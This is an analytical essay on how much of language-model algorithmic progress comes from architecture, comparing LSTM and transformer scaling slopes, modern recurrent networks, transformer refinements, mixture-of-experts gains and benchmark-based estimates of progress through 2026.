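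In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) used networks closer to the original LSTM than the xLSTM is. They replaced the attention in a modern transformer with adapted versions of the LSTM and of the GRU, a simpler gated network. To train them quickly, they calculated all the memory states of a passage together. The method starts with a guess for every state, measures how far each one departs from the network's update rule, and corrects them all at once. Three rounds of correction were enough for these networks, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than a plain step-by-step calculation.

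Danieli and colleagues simplified the recurrence so that the corrections would take little compute. Each number in the memory depends on its own previous value and not on the other numbers, and later layers mix the numbers instead. They also added a short convolution to combine neighboring tokens. Their largest models had about 7 billion parameters and, with the usual 20 tokens per parameter, took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to train.

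*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a GRU in a similar way. It trained all its models on the same 100 billion tokens, in passages of 4,096 tokens. The table gives the perplexities (lower is better).

| Comparison | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Danieli and colleagues, adapted LSTM, 7 billion parameters | 9.16 | 9.55 |
| Mishra and colleagues, GRU, 410 million parameters | 25.80 | 23.32 |
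| Mishra and colleagues, GRU, 7 billion parameters with mixture of experts | 14.80 | 14.94 |

If the lines fitted to Gundlach and colleagues' small models held up to Danieli and colleagues' largest budget, an LSTM's perplexity there would be about 75% higher than a modern transformer's. Danieli and colleagues' adapted LSTM instead had a perplexity 4% lower than the transformer's. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different text, but that difference can't explain so large a discrepancy.

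Neither study carefully measured scaling slopes. Mishra and colleagues' GRU went from clearly worse than the transformer to slightly better, the opposite of a growing transformer advantage, but one pair of models used mixture of experts and the other didn't. All their models used the same learning rate, which may have been a poor choice for the transformers. Danieli and colleagues wanted to show that recurrent networks can compete, not to find the best possible transformer.

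Mishra and colleagues attribute the weakness of older recurrent networks to their small memory. An LSTM or GRU stores its memory as a single list of numbers, and its table of connections grows with the square of the list's length, so enlarging the memory soon requires too many parameters. Their design stores a grid and forms each update by multiplying every number in one short list by every number in another, so lists of 64 and 16 numbers can update a grid of 1,024. With this larger memory, the recurrent network had a lower perplexity than the transformer at both sizes.

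However, average loss can hide a remaining weakness. On six tests of finding information in a given text, the GRU averaged about 20 points less than the transformer at both sizes (15.3 against 34.6, and 25.2 against 45.5). A transformer can go back to any earlier token, whereas a recurrent network must already have stored the right detail. Networks that used attention in only one layer out of eight did better on these tests than the pure transformer. Attention therefore seems to contribute something that recurrence lacks, though a network may need only a little of it.

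These results make it unlikely that attention alone gives the transformer its steep slope. The successful recurrent networks keep the transformer's deep stack of layers, feed-forward parts and normalization, and most also have a much larger memory than an LSTM. Any of these could be responsible. The results don't undermine the historical estimate, because developers in 2017 had ordinary LSTMs and got all of the transformer's components at once. But researchers might have reached similar efficiency by improving recurrent networks instead, although the successful networks rely heavily on ideas from transformers.

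### The theory that data sets the slope

If several very different architectures have nearly the same exponent, the cause may be the text they are trained on. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2024) treat learning as drawing a map of the data, which occupy only a small part of all the forms they could take. If that part has d dimensions, a network with N parameters can map it with points about N^(−1/d) apart. Having 100 times as many parameters makes the map ten times as fine when d is 2, but only about 1.26 times as fine when d is 20. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* summarizes the prediction as an exponent on the order of 1/d, and notes that exponents in practice are usually small and seem not to depend on the network's size once it is large enough.

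*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead treats a network's knowledge as a set of separate patterns in text, some useful very often and others rarely. It assumes that the k-th most useful pattern lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^−(1+α), and that networks learn the most useful patterns first. After a network has learned n patterns, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to n^−α. If every pattern takes up the same capacity, a network twice as large learns twice as many, and the exponent α depends only on how common the patterns are.

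Both theories predict parallel lines for two capable architectures trained on the same text. A more efficient architecture would need less capacity for each pattern, which would give a constant gain, like design P in the invented example. The xLSTM results fit this prediction well, but the LSTM's flatter slope doesn't.

The pattern theory is consistent with a flatter slope for the LSTM if rarer patterns take more of its capacity to store, perhaps because they depend on more distant text. If the k-th pattern takes capacity proportional to k^c, the first n patterns take capacity roughly proportional to n^(1+c), and the exponent falls from α to α/(1+c). A c of about 0.4 would divide the exponent by 1.4, which is about the ratio between the modern transformer's exponent and the LSTM's, although those exponents are for compute, not capacity. If an LSTM cannot learn some patterns at all, its loss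 will eventually stop falling, and no amount of compute will let it match a good transformer.

The other possibility is that the LSTMs in the experiment, with at most 1.2 million parameters in their recurrent layers, were too small for the theory to apply. In that case, the line could become steeper for larger LSTMs, and the transformer's advantage would level off.

Recent experiments support a role for data but don't rule out one for architecture. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on text from progressively simpler language models, the last of which chose each word based only on the previous one. The exponents shifted steadily in one direction as the text became simpler. But transformers trained on random walks through a network of points also followed scaling laws, even when the data had no power-law structure, so the unequal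 frequency of patterns can't be the only source of scaling laws. The experiments used only transformers, so they could not test whether an LSTM would have had the same exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced several standard scaling results with two-layer transformers and a context of 100 tokens, which is some evidence that small experiments on short passages can be informative.

### The experiment that would settle it

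The direct test is to train well-tuned LSTMs on compute budgets several orders of magnitude larger. Training at 10²⁰ FLOP would be enough, without going to 10²², because the possible slopes lead to clearly different losses there. At 10²⁰ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' fit gives the modern transformer a reducible loss of 1.19.

| Behavior of the LSTM | Its reducible loss at 10²⁰ FLOP | Total gain by 2023 |
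|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.0605 | 1.93 | 35,860 |
| Exponent of 0.067, as measured | 1.81 | 3,360 |
| Exponent of 0.0735 | 1.71 | 485 |
| As steep as the transformer above 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.52 | about 35 |

The losses in neighboring rows differ by at least 0.10. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by only about 0.02 between runs with different random starting values, so a few good runs could tell the cases apart. A budget of 10²⁰ FLOP is about a fiftieth of what Danieli and colleagues used to train each of their largest models. But the runs would be slow, because an ordinary LSTM has to process its tokens in order and their parallel method is practical only for the simplified recurrence.

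To be convincing, the experiment would need passages of at least 1,024 tokens, backpropagation through the whole passage, models of several depths, and separate tuning at each size. Putting the ordinary LSTM into a transformer's stack of layers, and then enlarging its memory, would also show which part of the architecture makes the slope steeper.

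## How much have changes to the transformer added since 2017?

Most language models are still transformers, but developers have replaced many parts of the 2017 design. When researchers test these changes one at a time in small models, each usually gives a gain of less than 2-fold. Mixture of experts is the main exception. Estimates of its gain range from under 2-fold to more than 20-fold, mostly because the studies hold different quantities equal when they compare models.

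### What changed inside the network

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The feed-forward network calculates a set of numbers for each token, then applies an activation function, a simple curve that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. Early GPT models used the GeLU curve. Many recent models use SwiGLU, which calculates a second set of numbers and multiplies the two sets together, so the network can turn individual signals up or down.

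Normalization rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a workable range. The original transformer normalized after each part of a layer, while later ones normalize before each part. Many also use RMSNorm, which, unlike the older method, doesn't subtract the mean.

Attention by itself does not account for word order, so the network needs a way to encode position. The 2017 design added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to the numbers representing each token. Rotary encoding instead rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. When the network compares a query at position m with a key at position n, the result depends on the two tokens and the distance m − n between them.

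Two further changes mainly save memory or computation. Some variants of attention store less information about earlier tokens. Mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested most of the smaller changes on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each change, they swapped one component, retuned the learning rate, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

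| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each part of a layer | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sine and cosine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

The optimizer and the schedule are part of the model recipe, not the architecture. All the gains apply to very small training runs, since a transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

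The gains also overlap. Four changes distinguish the modern transformer from the 2017-style one, and multiplying their separate gains gives a predicted 3.55-fold advantage, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 1.33-fold. This overlap explains nearly all of the gap between the modern transformer's predicted 21.7-fold and measured 7.9-fold gains over the LSTM, because switching from the LSTM to the 2017-style transformer contributes about 6-fold to both.

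Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of each design suit one another, and compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

A hypothetical example shows how large the exaggeration can be. Suppose an old design has an efficiency of 1, and a new design with two changed parts has an efficiency of 1.33. Suppose also that old and new parts work badly together, so that either mixture has an efficiency of only 0.7. Reverting either part of the new design suggests that the part multiplies efficiency by 1.33/0.7, or 1.9. Multiplying the two estimated gains gives 3.6, although the new design is only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one. Adding one new part to the old design would instead suggest that the part is harmful.

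The overlap may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. The 1.33-fold gain comes from lines fitted through models of many sizes. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report that individual training curves instead give a 2.7-fold gain, and a 5.9-fold gain for the modern transformer over the LSTM. The single ablations don't use fitted lines, so 2.7 is probably fairer to compare with 3.55.

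This choice affects the account of progress up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues allow a 2.6-fold gain for "other changes", which is roughly 1.33 multiplied by their assumed 2-fold gain from mixture of experts. Replacing 1.33 with 2.7 would raise the gain from other changes to 5.4-fold and its log share of the total from 12% to about 19%. They also treat the gain from the refinements as constant, although the modern transformer's fitted exponent is slightly higher (0.093 against 0.089). If that difference is real, the gain roughly doubles between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

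### Advances that need scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides advances into compute-independent ones, which give roughly the same gain at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help a lot at high compute but have little effect, or even hurt performance, at low compute.

The experiments tested several advances in GPT-2-style models of two sizes, trained on web text for 50,000 steps. Each advance's gain is the number of steps the baseline took divided by the number the altered model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If the altered model never reached that loss, the gain is based on how long both models took to reach the altered model's best loss.

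| Change | Class | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

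FlashAttention doesn't change the number of operations, so its true gain should be 1, and the measured 1.06 gives a rough idea of the noise. Layer normalization dates from 2016 and was part of the original transformer, so it doesn't count as progress since 2017. That leaves rotary encoding, whose gains of 1.35 and 1.87 are on either side of Gundlach and colleagues' 1.44.

These gains hardly overlap. Multiplying the first three gains predicts a combined gain of 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, close to the measured 3.48 and 1.80. One reason may be that Sanderson and colleagues added changes to a plain baseline instead of removing them from a finished design.

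As the theory predicts, the two compute-dependent changes did less harm in the larger model. But the supposedly compute-independent changes lost about half their combined gain. The evidence is weak, because the two models differ only about twofold in size and training stopped short of the roughly 600,000 steps that full training would have taken.

Some of the results for the larger model are inconsistent too. The reported losses are 3.54 for the baseline, 3.53 for multi-query attention and 3.42 for sparse attention. Both altered models did better than the baseline, so by the study's definition their gains should be at least 1. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already helping at 110 million parameters.

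The classification therefore depends mostly on published results, including those behind the study's estimate of a 20- to 50-fold gain from the transformer itself, which come from the translation experiments in the original transformer paper. The upper end of that range comes from comparing a transformer with an ensemble of convolutional networks, so it is only weak evidence of how large the transformer's advantage over LSTMs is.

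Multi-query attention is an example of compute dependence. A transformer runs several attention calculations, or heads, side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. While generating text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory to avoid recalculating them. In multi-query attention, all heads share one set of keys and values, so a model with 32 heads stores a thirty-second as much.

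In the original 2019 tests, which Sanderson and colleagues cite, this reduced the decoder's time per generated token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Training speed barely changed, and the model's predictions became slightly worse. Josephson (2025) explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the benefits were not obvious at first because researchers tested the method on small models, for which memory was not a major concern. As models grew, memory became a bottleneck, and developers of large models such as PaLM adopted the method.

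However, these benefits apply to running a model, not training it. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that multi-query attention has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 in training, so it adds almost nothing to algorithmic progress by that measure. Multi-query attention also depends on scale in a different way from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which saves more training compute as budgets grow.

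### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts is the strongest challenge to the view that later changes to the transformer added little. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts and picks the few that score highest. Developers can therefore add parameters by adding experts, with almost no change in the number of operations per token. The parameters used for a given token are called its active parameters.

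Forethought cites two studies as evidence against Gundlach and colleagues' assumption of a constant twofold gain. Both studies compare models at equal loss and count only operations, but they differ in other ways.

The higher estimate comes from Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They ran more than 100 experiments, varying expert size, model size and training length. Their fitted scaling laws predict that a mixture of experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense transformer trained with 20 times as much compute. Beyond 10²⁵ FLOP, the predicted factor exceeds 40.

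The calculation includes the router's operations but places no limit on memory, and the expert layers have 64 times as many parameters as the feed-forward layers they replace. The largest mixture-of-experts models tested had 3.7 billion parameters in total and were trained on at most 130 billion tokens. Because few of the parameters were active, this training took less than 10²⁰ FLOP. The 20-fold estimate is therefore slightly outside the range of the experiments, and the 40-fold estimate is far outside it.

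In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models, setting the learning rate and batch size separately for each compute budget. Their formula predicts a gain of just over 7-fold at 10²² FLOP for a design that activates about 3% of its experts. They then tested the formula by training two larger models on the same trillion tokens.

| | Mixture of experts | Dense transformer |
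|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Average test score | 45.5 | 44.0 |

The final training losses of the mixture of experts and the dense model differed by only about 0.01. With the same number of tokens, compute is roughly proportional to active parameters, so the mixture of experts matched the dense model with about a seventh of the compute. The dense model was a reasonable baseline, since the best split between size and data would have reduced its compute by only about 7%, according to the Chinchilla formula. But the mixture of experts needed almost three times as much memory for its parameters.

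The two studies disagree by more than their quoted gains suggest, because those gains are for different amounts of compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula from Tian and colleagues gives a gain of about 4.5-fold, compared with 20-fold in the earlier study. They attribute the difference partly to the earlier study's sparser design, which used one expert in 64 rather than one in 32. They also note that the earlier study used the same training settings for every experiment, which can make a comparison unfair if the best settings change with scale.

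Both studies find that the gain grows slowly with compute. Ten times the compute raises the gain by about 26% in Tian and colleagues' formula and by about 15% in Krajewski and colleagues' predictions. The same increase in compute more than doubles the transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues support the assumed 2-fold gain with a different kind of evidence, citing an image-recognition study that found slightly less than 2-fold and several language-model comparisons. One of these, *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025), compares mixture-of-experts and dense models with the same total number of parameters and the same compute. This removes the main advantage of a mixture of experts, which is that it can have many more parameters than a dense model for the same compute.

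Even so, a mixture of experts with 2 billion parameters, 20% of them active, predicted held-out text better than a dense model with the same compute and slightly worse than one with 1.8 times as much. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a gain in compute efficiency of about 1.4-fold. In every category of tests, a 7-billion-parameter mixture of experts outperformed a dense model with 1.9 times the compute.

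At the smaller size, the mixture of experts processed 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model, because each token took less compute. To make the amount of text equal too, Li and colleagues trained other mixtures of experts on the dense models' smaller datasets, repeating the text. The repetition made their predictions only slightly worse, and these mixtures of experts still beat the dense models.

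Limited memory can also reverse the trend with scale. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) calculated the best number of experts for models that must fit on given hardware. On a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, the best number falls from at least 32 at 10²¹ FLOP to 16 at 10²², 8 at 10²³ and 1 (an ordinary dense model) at 10²⁴. With eight such chips, 16 experts are still best at 10²⁴ FLOP. The gain therefore keeps growing only if developers add memory along with compute.

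| Study | What the mixture of experts has more of | Gain in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Parameters | 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Tian and colleagues | Parameters | about 7 at 10²² FLOP |
| Li and colleagues, 2 billion parameters | Training tokens | about 1.4 at 10²¹ FLOP |

A compute-equivalent gain counts only operations, so a comparison that does not limit memory fits the definition best. The 7-fold estimate is also the best supported, because two full training runs near the relevant budget confirmed it. For developers with tightly limited memory, a constant 2-fold gain is a better estimate.

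However, 7-fold is probably too high for the historical total. Gundlach and colleagues cover progress only up to 2023, and the two larger estimates are for designs that came out later. Li and colleagues note that many widely used open models, including Meta's LLaMA models, remained dense. A typical model of 2023 would have had little or none of this gain, even if the idea was already available.

If the 7-fold gain from mixture of experts multiplies with the 1.33- to 2.7-fold gain from the smaller refinements, the changes since 2017 give a combined gain of about 9- to 19-fold at 10²² FLOP. No one has tested whether the gains multiply at that scale.

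### A tally since 2018

Steve Byrnes makes a similar estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He thinks the transformer made a huge difference, and that later improvements to the learning algorithm have added perhaps 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts optimizers and tokenizers as well as architecture, but not better data or faster use of hardware.

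Byrnes's tally multiplies three factors. He starts with the 2-fold gain from mixture of experts and raises it to 3-fold because a commenter pointed out refinements in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. He allows less than 1.5-fold for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2-fold for tricks they left out. The product is 9-fold. Only the second factor is close to a measurement, and the third is a guess. Using the 7-fold estimate for mixture of experts instead would raise the total to about 21-fold.

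Another commenter argues that the list is far too short and names many techniques from recent models that the ablations did not cover. One is Muon, an optimizer that the commenter credits with a 2-fold gain by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that such advances matter but are outside the period their paper covers, which ends in mid-2023.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, which is roughly 600 times cheaper to train than GPT-2 was. According to nanochat's developer, Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73. Byrnes divides the saving into four factors.

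| Source of the saving | Factor | Log share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training text | 8 | 33% | Guess |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% | General trend of 30% more operations per dollar each year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% | Guess |
| More efficient use of hardware | 2.5 | 14% | Guess |

The ratio of the two costs gives the total gain, and dividing out the hardware trend gives a factor of about 100 for the other three sources combined. Byrnes could have divided that 100 quite differently. Byrnes's estimate of a 5-fold gain from learning algorithms is close to the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han measured for model recipes, but neither number isolates architecture.

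### What a FLOP count misses

Some of the most useful changes to the transformer hardly appear in any of these estimates, including a group that makes long texts practical. Without changes to attention, the memory needed for a long text would leave the chips idle most of the time. Byrnes describes multi-query attention as the first step, which reduced memory use but made predictions worse. Later variants recovered most of the lost quality while keeping memory use low. Another technique, YaRN, adapts a model trained mostly on short texts to much longer ones with little extra training. Byrnes considers these advances very important but couldn't find a way to quantify them.

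Gundlach and colleagues could not have measured such benefits in their ablations, because they used passages of only 128 tokens. They expect the gain from rotary encoding, for example, to depend on the length of the text.

Gundlach and colleagues note that other changes, such as RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules, save few operations but make training runs more stable and more likely to succeed. A comparison of successful runs doesn't count the compute these changes save by preventing failed runs.

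A FLOP count also doesn't measure how well the network uses its hardware. FlashAttention had a gain of about 1 in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, but it shortened training from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. It computes attention in pieces, which reduces slow transfers between parts of a chip's memory.

Across the industry, such work has mostly prevented losses in utilization, the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. One commenter on Byrnes's essay lists 30% for a 2019 model on a single chip, 46% for PaLM on about 6,000 chips, and 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,000. The figures changed little even though larger clusters spend more time passing data between chips. Byrnes infers that engineers have to keep improving their methods just to hold utilization steady, so much innovation produces no visible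 gain.

Mixture of experts, by contrast, looks better than it is when only operations are counted. Sending tokens to different experts breaks up the large calculations that chips handle best, so the model uses less of their capacity. Partly to allow for this, Li and colleagues included a dense model with about twice the compute in their comparison. In a timing test by Krajewski and colleagues, dividing each expert into 8 smaller ones gave the best results for a given training time, while dividing it into 16 did worse because routing took too long.

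## Can architecture explain the faster gains since 2023?

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023, found that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold each year. Estimates for the years since then range from 6-fold to 60-fold a year. Developers were already using transformers by then, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the faster gains. Later changes to the transformer might, if they were large enough.

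### Inferring a rate from benchmark scores

The newer estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss. Models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 38 benchmarks on a common scale. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

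C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models, without using release dates or compute. The fit put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65.

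They then related capability to training compute F:

C_m = k·ln F + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b (not the benchmark label in the first formula) measures the quality of everything else. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

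The result depends heavily on k. LLaMA 2 gives k = 0.20 and a 4-fold yearly gain, while LLaMA 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. A lower k means that extra compute helps less, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to better methods. Including statistical error, the range is 1- to 50-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and got a central estimate of 9-fold.

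Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median slope for 2023–2025 was a 16-fold reduction in compute a year. A weighted average, with weights he chose by judgment, was about 60-fold, equivalent to halving the required compute every two months. For the following year he expected about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

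Scher calls this catch-up progress, because it measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for a capability that someone has already reached. The first model to reach a level may have used more compute than necessary. If it used five times as much as the best methods of its day required, and an efficient developer matches it a year later with methods that are 6 times better, the measured gain is 30-fold. A commenter on the full version of the post argues that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drive Scher's result, and expects that without them it would resemble earlier estimates. If so, 6-fold is a better guide than 16 or 60 to how fast the best methods improved.

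### What the totals include

Both estimates divide a finished model's performance by the compute used in its own training. Anything that raises scores without raising that compute counts as an efficiency gain, even if it has nothing to do with the network's architecture.

Distillation is one example, because the compute counted for the student model doesn't include the compute spent on its teacher. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. But training on large amounts of text written by a stronger model can have a similar effect, and outsiders can't always tell whether a developer has done this.

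Developers also train models for particular kinds of test. Claude models, for instance, did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than the common scale predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Comparing scores with the scale can reveal this specialization when laboratories train for different tests, but if they all train for the same ones, their specialization will look like a general rise in capability.

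Post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, probably matters most. Reasoning models are transformers trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg credited early reasoning models with a roughly tenfold gain. At 6-fold a year, that is about 15 months of progress from one change in training.

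Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show the same change in different measures. The table gives pre-training loss, which reinforcement learning doesn't affect, and the score on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The numbers come from an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
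|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so only models from the same company are comparable. GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 is far more capable, scoring 0.51 higher on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. With k = 0.168, closing that gap through compute alone would take about 21 times as much compute, and the three LLaMA generations give figures from 13 to 70. A tenfold gain from reasoning is therefore plausible and may be too low, although OpenAI may have made other improvements between the two models. Part of the gain also comes from the much larger amount of compute a reasoning model uses on each answer, which training compute doesn't include.

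The timing roughly fits too. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for other models. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before those models came out.

### How much architecture could supply

These estimates exclude the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, which is central to Gundlach and colleagues' account of progress before 2023. Both compare newer transformers with older ones, so any advantage over the LSTM that the two models share equally cancels out, however large it has become.

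Even with an LSTM as the reference, the advantage would grow too slowly to explain the faster gains. Gundlach and colleagues' exponents imply that it grows by about 73% a year when training compute follows its historical trend of 4.1-fold growth a year. The table compares this with the new estimates over two years.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over two years | Log share of the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM | Log share of a 7-fold gain from mixture of experts |
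|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 36 | 31% | 54% |
| Scher, median | 16 | 256 | 20% | 35% |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 3,600 | 13% | 24% |

The last column shows the best case for architecture. It assumes that a developer moved from a dense transformer to a mixture of experts in those two years and got the full 7-fold gain that Tian and colleagues measured. If progress ran at 6-fold a year, that gain would account for about half of it. But a developer can switch only once, and one that had done so by 2023 would gain nothing more from it. The gain from mixture of experts also rises only slowly with scale, so more compute adds little to it.

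The other published changes are smaller. Patel and Han measured a gain of 1.24-fold a year from complete model recipes, though their small experiments may have missed gains that appear at scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't test for such gains either, because they had too little data to estimate how the yearly improvement changes with scale. Their formula assumes it is the same at every budget.

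### Progress below 10²⁶ operations

The case against a growing architectural advantage would be stronger if models had improved quickly without using much more compute, and Anthropic's disclosure seems to be evidence that they did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling-law study, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has clarified that this count includes post-training.

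An advantage that grows with compute increases only when compute does. If budgets stayed nearly flat while capabilities rose quickly, the gains must have come from something else, such as better data, better post-training or model changes that Anthropic has not published. Kaplan's statement doesn't show which. His post is about how to set limits on AI development, and neither 机器之心 nor Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) breaks down the progress by source.

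However, compute could still have grown under a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations. A developer could go from 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵, a ninefold increase, without crossing it. The word "most" also allows for exceptions among the strongest models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that the statement would still be true if the Mythos and Fable models had used more than 10²⁶. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that the model is about five times larger.

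Still, hidden growth in compute would probably explain only a small part of the progress. Claude's score on Anthropic's index rose from 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by early December 2026. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 to capability, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 a year. Tenfold growth would account for about eight months of progress at that pace. This calculation assumes that newer models gain as much from extra compute as LLaMA models did, but a better architecture could have increased that gain.

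Kaplan's claim is also about a single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A laboratory with more compute can find better methods sooner, even if its final training runs don't get larger.

### What laboratories have not published

The data from 2026 are more consistent with gains from architecture than those from the preceding years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pre-training losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, with the larger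 GPT-4.5 as an exception. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because efficiency can rise while the loss stays flat. This would happen if a new design reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute and the developer used the saving to make a cheaper model.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. The decline was about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. Reinforcement learning can't explain a lower pre-training loss because it happens after pre-training. The possible explanations are more compute, better text and a better model recipe, which includes the architecture.

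An ordinary explanation may account for OpenAI's faster gains. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and much more compute at once. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that a tokenizer change may have distorted the earlier part of the curve, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

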